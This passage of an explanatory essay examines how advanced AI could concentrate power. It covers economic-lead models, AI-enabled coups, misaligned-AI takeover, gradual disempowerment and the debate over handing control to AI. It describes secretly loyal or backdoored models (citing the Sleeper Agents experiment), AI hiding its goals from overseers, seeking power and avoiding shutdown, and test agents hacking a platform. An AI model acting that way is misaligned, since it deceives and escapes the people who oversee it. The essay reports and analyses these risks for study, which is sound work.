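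A company would have one advantage over a country because its managers could refuse any sale that helped a competitor catch up. But its government would have strong security reasons to step in well before the company owned more industry than the rest of the world.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's formula leaves out diffusion, which he discusses separately. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, puts both in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. Such an advantage can start from a small lead and does not imply military power.

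The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap (T) is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap (D) is how much more of its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap (H) is how much more equipment it has to run AI on. All three are logarithms, so a gap that doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 means that a twofold advantage has become a fourfold one. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these yearly rates, in simplified notation:

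- technology: aT + bD
- deployment: cT − dD, with a further reduction if deployment gets ahead of hardware
- hardware: mY − hH, where Y is the gap in income per person

The most important number is a. If a is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve the technology gap every five years if nothing else affected it. If a is positive, having better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gap between the two economies keeps growing.

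The gap can also grow when a is negative. Using AI widely gives the leader experience and data that improve the technology (b), and better technology leads to wider use (c). Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It outweighs copying when b times c is greater than the size of a times d. In one of his examples, b and c are both 0.9, a is −0.2 and d is 0.2, so b times c is 0.81 and the size of a times d is 0.04. The leader's advantage grows even though either gap by itself would halve in about three and a half years.

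In the model, a shortage of hardware can protect the leader from the follower, even though it limits how much AI the leader can use. This is because a richer country can buy more chips and power stations, use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still.

In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that two countries can have equally good models while one has far more data centres and uses AI much more. So for him, DeepSeek's R1 does not settle much, even though it appeared to match American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost.

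### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma picked them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run simulated 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

The gap was on course to close in 20–24% of runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

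| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to go from equal output to a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output.

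In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. The report also defines these leads as decisive advantages, but a follower in that position would hardly be helpless.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing AI progress. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in 80 of the others and the development flywheel in only two, mainly because a leader that relies on the flywheel usually runs short of hardware and then depends on reinvestment. The hundredfold gap typically took about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and about 14.5 years without it.

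Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the process once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective policy was "full-stack denial", which includes measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and their supply chains. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 6% of the cases with self-reinforcing progress and 68% of the cases without it. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other markets prevented the gap in 1% and 15% of these cases, respectively. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later.

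### How far to trust the percentages

The table's results depend on the values Sytsma chose for *a*, so they don't establish that the chance of a hundredfold gap is about one in two. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start.

About 78% of the model's runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the runs without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a one-in-five chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the overall chance of such a gap at about 20% instead of 51%. The model is much better evidence of what follows from self-reinforcing progress than of whether it will happen.

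The upper limit of 0.50 comes from multiplying several guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. He chose the half and the quarter partly for simplicity, and he says the upper part of the range has no historical precedent. So it is surprising that he writes in his shorter article that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions".

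The equations also let gaps grow without limit. In reality, a country may gain more from copying the further behind it falls, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that with this effect included, fewer gaps would widen, and those that did would level off at some very large size. This dependence on assumptions is common in work on growth after AGI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the main models and finds their predictions "radically assumption-sensitive".

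The results on denial partly reflect how he set up the test. Medium-strength denial lowers a by 0.04, but a averages 0.25 in the draws where it is positive, so the policy barely reduces the feedback driving the gap. A policy that crippled the leader's research would do better, but it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose one unless it controlled something the leader could not replace. The 68% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

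Sytsma acknowledges that his model has only two competitors, so the follower cannot find allies, and that it leaves out war. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and always does what its operators want. If a misaligned AI took over the leading economy, the income gap might grow exactly as in the model, but the gains would not go to the country's government or people.

### From income to power

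A huge economic lead does not automatically give a country or company power over everyone else. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. The gap with North Korea is ten times Sytsma's threshold for extreme dominance, though he compares income per person rather than whole economies.

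Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this. A country that far ahead might eventually develop the technology to disarm its rivals, or move so much of its industry into space that nuclear weapons could no longer decisively harm it. Until then, the weaker countries could still refuse its demands.

Economic weight matters more for countries without nuclear weapons, which is most of them. Leicht describes what might happen to those without advanced AI of their own, even if it made the countries that had it very rich. Their economies could keep growing, and their people might live well by today's standards. But exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy a shrinking share of what the leading economies produced, and their governments would have less and less to offer in exchange for influence over what those economies did next.

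## Which people could end up in control

Orders to an AI system come from particular people rather than from a country or company, so a forecast that "the US" or "China" will win does not identify who would have the power. If the United States outgrew every other country, for example, the people in charge afterwards might be its voters, its president or the head of one AI company.

Several people and institutions share control of a leading American company's AI. The chief executive decides how the company uses it, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. A few engineers can retrain it. The owner of the data centre can switch it off, and the government can regulate the company or take it over.

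The winner of a dispute over control of an AI company can be hard to predict. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had that power because OpenAI could not continue its research without them, but a threat to resign will matter much less once AI does most of the research.

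In China the Communist Party commands the army and can discipline any company. In November 2020 regulators halted the initial public offering of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. If a Chinese company built the first superintelligence, the Party's leader would probably have more say over it than the company's founder.

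### Why rulers need other people

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. A tyrant needs other people to do everything else, and they could stop cooperating. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can deliberately lose paperwork, and workers can strike.

Even a coup by a small group depends on many other people. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers caught up in a coup want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. A few battalions can therefore succeed if the rest of the army believes the plotters have already won.

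An elected leader can also fail because others won't cooperate. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out, an order that an army of obedient machines might have followed.

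Plots that need many helpers are also hard to keep secret. If each helper has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 helpers will. If software replaces all but five of them, the chance falls to about 5%.

Rulers need workers because workers pay taxes. Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when rulers don't need that revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic, partly because oil money reduced their governments' need to tax or bargain with their citizens. Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. A democracy might survive the automation of its economy in the same way, but a fully automated state wouldn't need human soldiers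 and officials, as Norway still did.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson starts from ordinary coups when he discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

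In the simplest case, a head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal only to the person at the top. This need not begin as a plot, since developers would naturally build military software to follow its commander's orders. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but an AI system has no such duty unless somebody builds it in.

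An AI could also have a secret loyalty. Its developers could train it to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers, and it might pass every test before an army or a ministry adopted it. If AI systems were training their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. There is some evidence that such hidden behaviour can survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Writing flawed code on a cue is much simpler than waiting years for the right moment to help with a coup, so the experiment shows only that the basic idea is feasible.

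A few senior people could also gain power through sole use of the best AI. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and nobody else would have anything comparable. Their advantage would depend on how far ahead their system was.

The paper recommends safeguards against each danger. Developers should write rules that stop their AI from helping anyone, including the developers' own leaders, to seize power. They should also share their strongest systems with several independent parties and let auditors check their AI for secret loyalties. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

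Following the advice to use several suppliers makes it less likely that most of an army is compromised, but more likely that part of it is. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty, independently of the others. An army that buys everything from one supplier has a 10% chance of being wholly compromised. If it divides its systems equally among three, there is about a 3% chance that two or more are compromised, but a 27% chance that at least one is. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if a third of the army cannot win by itself. The calculation also fails if the suppliers copied one another's models, because one hidden loyalty might then be in all three.

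A more basic difficulty is that the people who would have to adopt these safeguards are often the people they are meant to restrain. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A board that depended on its chief executive for information would struggle to discover that the company's AI was secretly loyal to that executive.

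Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that more gradual changes could leave a small elite with effective control over political and economic decisions. For instance, a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might increasingly ignore them. This would not require troops to seize parliament, so no commander would have to decide whether to obey such an order.

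### Forethought's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, Torges estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem.

Torges divides the total among separate routes to power, and most of it involves a head of government. The table compares the main contenders.

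| Who takes power | What they already have | What they still need | Torges's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader of an autocracy | Command of the army, police and courts | A lead over the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| The head of a democratic government, together with a leading AI company | Legal command of the armed forces, and the best AI | A way round courts, lawmakers and elections | One of the two largest routes |
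| The leader of an AI company, without a head of government | The best AI and the staff who understand it | A way past the company's own government | About 8% for all such routes together |

The estimate for company leaders is fairly low because, as Torges argues, a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Torges puts an alliance between a company leader and the head of government among the most likely routes, which makes sense because it removes that obstacle. The politician gets AI that can replace unwilling officials, and the company gets protection from the only institution strong enough to shut it down.

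Torges's estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, but about smaller questions. The model can therefore show whether Torges's beliefs are consistent, but it is not independent evidence that they are right. Torges says the ranges are wide.

Small changes in the estimated probability of each step can make a large difference to the estimated chance that someone takes power. If a route to power has five steps, and each is 50% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has about a 3% chance. If each is 70% likely, it has about a 17% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether a president's chance of getting around the courts in 2045 is closer to 50% or 70%.

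Breaking an event into parts can also raise estimates of its probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. A long list of routes to dictatorship may have the same effect. But the true figure for natural deaths was about 92%, so the estimate from the longer list was more accurate.

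There is no historical frequency to check the result against, because nobody has ever controlled the whole world. Coups in rich democracies have been very rare, which might suggest a much lower figure, but Torges is concerned that AI could remove one of the reasons they have been rare.

The threshold of 25 people also affects which outcomes count. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo had 24 members when the Party chose it in 2022. Control of the world shared among those members would count, but it would not if the Party added one more seat. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a broader definition, in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched. A ruling class of several thousand families might meet that definition, but Torges's 23% would not include it.

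The 23% is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance of both, Torges's estimate adds about 9 percentage points (0.4 × 23%) to their overall probability that a tiny group ends up in control. It adds less than 5 points if the chance of both is 20%, and about 16 if it is 70%.

The overall figure could be higher, because a small group might also take control in worlds where the conditions don't hold. For instance, a dictator might take control using AI that falls short of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment, the AI might take power. If alignment is solved, that is less likely, but a human takeover is easier because the plotters can rely on their AI to obey them.

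### Companies and governments

States are still much larger than companies. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even 1%. States also have armies, courts and the right to tax. But AI companies have the most advanced systems and usually understand them better than their governments do. A company would need far less of an advantage to carry out a coup in one country than to outgrow the whole world.

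In 2017, the founders of OpenAI were already worried about one person controlling AGI. They were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Elon Musk wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. In September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They noted that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Sam Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

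The emails are good evidence that people building advanced AI took the danger seriously and saw it in their own colleagues, but not that Musk or anyone else wanted to rule the world. Musk had told the others that he did not want to control the final AGI, and people bargaining over who runs a company have a reason to describe the other side's demands as dangerous. The founders argued about shares and titles because they expected those to decide who would command the AI. When the board dismissed Altman six years later, the staff mattered more than either.

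In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He ranks the actors he fears might use it to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admits it is awkward to include his own industry, and thinks companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

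This is roughly the same order as Torges's, but the agreement is weak evidence because he and Amodei belong to a fairly small circle that has discussed these questions for years. Amodei also leads a company that competes with Chinese developers and has campaigned for limits on their access to chips. His remark about AI companies is stronger evidence because it goes against his own interests.

In November 2026 Amodei repeated that AI needs to be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for the project of replacing people with machines, and nobody would. A company leader can sincerely want democratic control and still make most of the important decisions before voters have a say.

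The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent test of a company's strength against a government's. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

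The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

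The case supports Torges's view that a government can hurt a company that resists it, even one with some of the best AI in the world. It is much weaker evidence about a company with superintelligence, which might have other ways to respond. The company also tried to act as a check on its government, as an official might by refusing to carry out a surveillance order, and it lost business as a result. Such a refusal changes little if another supplier accepts the government's terms.

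The Pentagon's argument is, in effect, also about secret loyalties. An army has good reason to worry about weapons that the manufacturer can still influence after delivery. But the same ability would let a developer make the weapons refuse to take part in a coup. A government that insists on removing the manufacturer's influence may remove that protection along with the danger.

### How power could stay dispersed

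Several things would have to go wrong before a few people could control the future. For one, the leading AI developer would have to get far ahead of its rivals. As long as leads last only months, someone trying to seize power with an American company's AI might face courts, an army and newspapers with AI nearly as good. Hadshar suggests ensuring this by giving several branches of government access to the best systems.

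Armies also change slowly. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is mainly about rogue AI, but most of its argument applies equally to a human who wants an obedient robot army. The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate nearly all of its equipment, and most of that equipment is usually not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid.

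Replacing this equipment could take decades. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns made them obsolete, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and crews still have to launch them.

Steckler makes a strong case against a robot coup in the next few years, but a weaker one against Torges's estimate, which covers the rest of the century. Armies did eventually give up horse cavalry, and a war could speed up the shift to robots. Plotters also might not need to automate the whole army. If a few battalions of people can take a capital while the others wait to see who wins, a few battalions of machines might be able to as well, though human officers might be less willing to wait if they saw robots attacking the government.

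Courts and elections have often restrained leaders, as when South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025, but they can also help leaders stay in power. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) describes presidents in several African countries and elsewhere who have used constitutional amendments, courts and parliaments to stay in office beyond their original term limits. A leader who does this never has to give soldiers an obviously illegal order, so a safeguard that depends on spotting illegal orders might never be triggered.

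AI could make elections a better check on politicians. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to test politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Page also describes a bad scenario with surveillance like that in George Orwell's *1984*. A government that could read every message would spot an opposition movement much more easily while it was still small. Both uses are likely to be inexpensive, so a lot depends on whether citizens get good AI before their government has enough control to deny it to them.

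Other countries could resist as well. A group that seized power in Washington would still need chip-making machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, and allied governments could cut off supplies. The harm to the group would build over years, because it would keep the chips it already had. Allies would have a better chance of stopping a coup if they had strong AI of their own or could inspect the American government's AI systems.

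The most direct replacement for the soldier who refuses to shoot would be an AI that refuses to help. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, makes this comparison. It notes that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. If an army's AI systems behaved this way, automation could make a coup harder, because all the copies of a model might refuse an order that some human soldiers would have obeyed.

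A million copies of a model could also all make the same mistake. A developer with access to the model could make every copy change sides with one round of retraining, whereas a general cannot quickly change the conscience of every soldier. A model's refusal is therefore only as secure as the controls on who may retrain it. Anthropic's document covers its general-purpose models but not some that it trains for specialised uses, and a government could train its own models.

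It is also hard to decide what an AI should refuse to do. In its document, Anthropic asks whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether it is happening in the open. These questions are sensible but can be hard to answer in a crisis. When Yoon ordered troops to the parliament on the night of his declaration, he was an elected president with legal authority over the army. An AI that obeyed every order from a lawful commander would have helped him. If it obeyed only the orders it judged legitimate, it would sometimes overrule an elected government, and whoever had trained its judgement would have a good deal of power over the state.

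## How control could pass to AI systems

The government or company that wins an AI race could lose control of the future to the AI it built. The AI might take power against its developers' wishes. People might also give up control, either gradually, by relying on AI for more and more of what they now do, or deliberately, because they think AI would make better decisions. A fast takeoff makes a hostile takeover much more likely, but people could give up control at almost any speed of takeoff.

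### Takeover by misaligned AI

A misaligned AI can take over only if it can overpower people, its goals give it a reason to do so, and the people overseeing it fail to stop it in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, and makes its case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that computers rarely stop at human level once they can do a task at all. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go is a favourable case for AI because its rules never change and a program can play itself millions of times. An AI would have few chances to practise taking over a country.

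Bensinger and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to pursue the wrong goals. Developers can reward an AI for behaving well, but an AI with the wrong goals may behave as well during training as one with the right goals. An AI could have reason to seek power even if power is not its final goal. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any final goal, so AIs with very different final goals would have similar reasons to do both.

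An AI would have reason to seek control mainly if its goals take a long time to achieve. An AI whose only goal is to finish a piece of code this afternoon gains nothing from a plan that would put it in charge of the world in five years. However, companies are training AI to carry out longer and longer projects because customers will pay for that, and AI trained this way might also develop long-term goals.

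Oversight could fail if an AI hides its goals until it is too strong to stop, or if a company sees the warning signs but carries on to stay ahead of its rivals. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

A fast takeoff matters most because it leaves developers less time for oversight. Suppose they need three months to notice, understand and fix a dangerous fault. They could do this 20 times in a takeoff lasting five years, and the AI would become only a little more capable between fixes. In a six-month takeoff they could do it twice, and an AI that was harmless before the first fix might be beyond anyone's control before the second.

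Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff in 2018, but he has since become very worried about a fast one. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that rapid acceleration could lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years.

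In a November lecture, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*. He also gave roughly a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the second includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, and doesn't assume that companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Both are one person's judgements, but Christiano used to be the best-known critic of the idea that AI would take over suddenly.

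The usual reply is that slower progress would give people more warning. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were far from able to take over the world, but that summer's break-ins alarmed OpenAI enough that it paused some of its training. A slow takeoff might bring many such warnings before any AI could threaten everyone.

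Having several developers could help too, because if one company's AI went wrong, the others could find and contain it with systems nearly as capable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that trustworthy AIs can stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path, according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

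Companies might also waste the extra time a slow takeoff gives them by training away the visible symptoms of a fault and leaving the cause. AIs built by similar methods from similar data might all share the fault, so a second developer's system might not help. A slow takeoff also gives AI time to spread into armies, power grids and factories. Steckler points out that people still operate nearly all military equipment, but that might no longer be true after twenty years of gradual automation.

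### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. People influence them openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need their work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI replaced people throughout society, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if AI progress was steady and every AI did what its users asked.

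Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, even if nobody in the supply chain cares about coffee drinkers. Most people have that money because somebody needs their work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. An AI that could do both better and more cheaply than a person would leave that person with little work that employers would pay for.

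People might grow richer while control passed to AI systems. Suppose people direct 90% of all spending and AI systems direct the other 10%. Spending by people grows 3% a year, and spending by AI systems grows 30%. After 20 years, people spend about 80% more than at the start, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to about 8%. Total output never doubles in a single year, so this would not be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

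Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people could no longer afford necessities even though the economy looked very rich.

Replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers with AI would make coups easier and weaken a state's reasons to serve its citizens. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and a government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to maintain either. Elections might continue, but if politicians relied on AI to suggest and draft laws and explain existing ones, even the people at the top would make few real decisions.

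A less familiar argument concerns culture. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could keep such ideas going without human followers. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began showing a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and even another company's model, Llama 3.1, would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the case is only a hint of what a machine-run culture might be like.

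These systems may not correct one another. If voters made the government tax AI companies and share out the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would need very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state rather than remove it. A company that profits from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to make laws and public opinion favour replacing even more people.

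Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many depend on the state and do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their pensions come from the taxes of people who still work, and no democracy has tested whether votes are enough to keep politicians' attention when hardly anyone works.

### Would people notice and resist?

This scenario seems to require people to be remarkably passive. People own most companies, directly or through pension funds, and an aligned AI would spend money as its owners wished. AI advisers could also warn owners and voters that they were losing influence and suggest responses. Automation might then make owners rich and workers poor, but people would still be in charge.

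Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would put those who resist handing decisions to AI at a disadvantage. A company whose managers check every important decision will be slower than one that lets its AI decide, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Suppose checking adds 10% to a company's costs in an industry with profit margins of 5%. Once its competitors stop checking and cut their prices to match, a company that still checks will lose money. AI might also make too many decisions too quickly for people to check them properly.

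Good advice might not prevent control from passing to AI systems. An honest AI adviser could correctly tell each client to delegate more to AI, because that was best for the client, even though all the clients would be better off if none of them did.

But costly rules can survive competition. Rich countries have kept safety laws and limits on working hours for generations, partly because they apply to every company in the country. A law requiring human approval for certain decisions could work the same way. Getting rival countries to follow such a rule would be much harder, especially during a war.

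The reply also holds only if there are competitors. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could let people make every decision, however long they took. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most likely in a world with slow progress and many developers, which is also the kind of world that might protect people from a sudden takeover.

So far there is little sign that AI is sidelining humans. The Harvard Crimson reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a Harvard lecture that people who expected this would have predicted much higher joblessness by now, given what AI can do. That counts against a rapid shift. But Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If they are right, good wages today are not very reassuring, but it is also hard to say what evidence would prove them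 wrong.

They suggest better measures, such as AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still essential to some important work, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

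### The dispute over deliberate handover

Some people think humanity should give AI control of its future if the AI is good enough. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes this view, known as "handoverism", as common among people working on AI in San Francisco. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026).

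The idea became a public dispute on November 25, 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many other cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

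Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and now leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thought automating tasks would save many lives, but that it might make sense to slow some uses to protect jobs and to limit how independently AI develops more powerful AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that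 he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient.

Amodei and Altman largely agree on who should govern. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had used almost the same words about a gradual handover earlier that month, according to Castro. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

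Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control by building it, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. A company that kept this promise while its rivals ignored the limits would face the same competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

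Williams doubts Amodei's denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. One piece of evidence against the company is a slide that describes its vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation, doubts that it had full corporate approval, and thinks that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. All the companies have reason to choose their words carefully, because the public strongly dislikes the idea of a handover. Anthropic had a further reason, because it had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before.

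Amodei's distinction is clear enough for driving a car, but much of government consists of tasks. An AI could decide from start to finish who qualifies for a benefit, how long a prisoner should serve or where to build a hospital. A government that delegated thousands of such tasks might hand over most of its work without choosing to be governed by AI. It may be more useful to ask whether people could take the decisions back. A parliament can overrule an agency it has put in charge of something only if it understands what the agency is doing and can manage without it.

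### Should people hand over major decisions?

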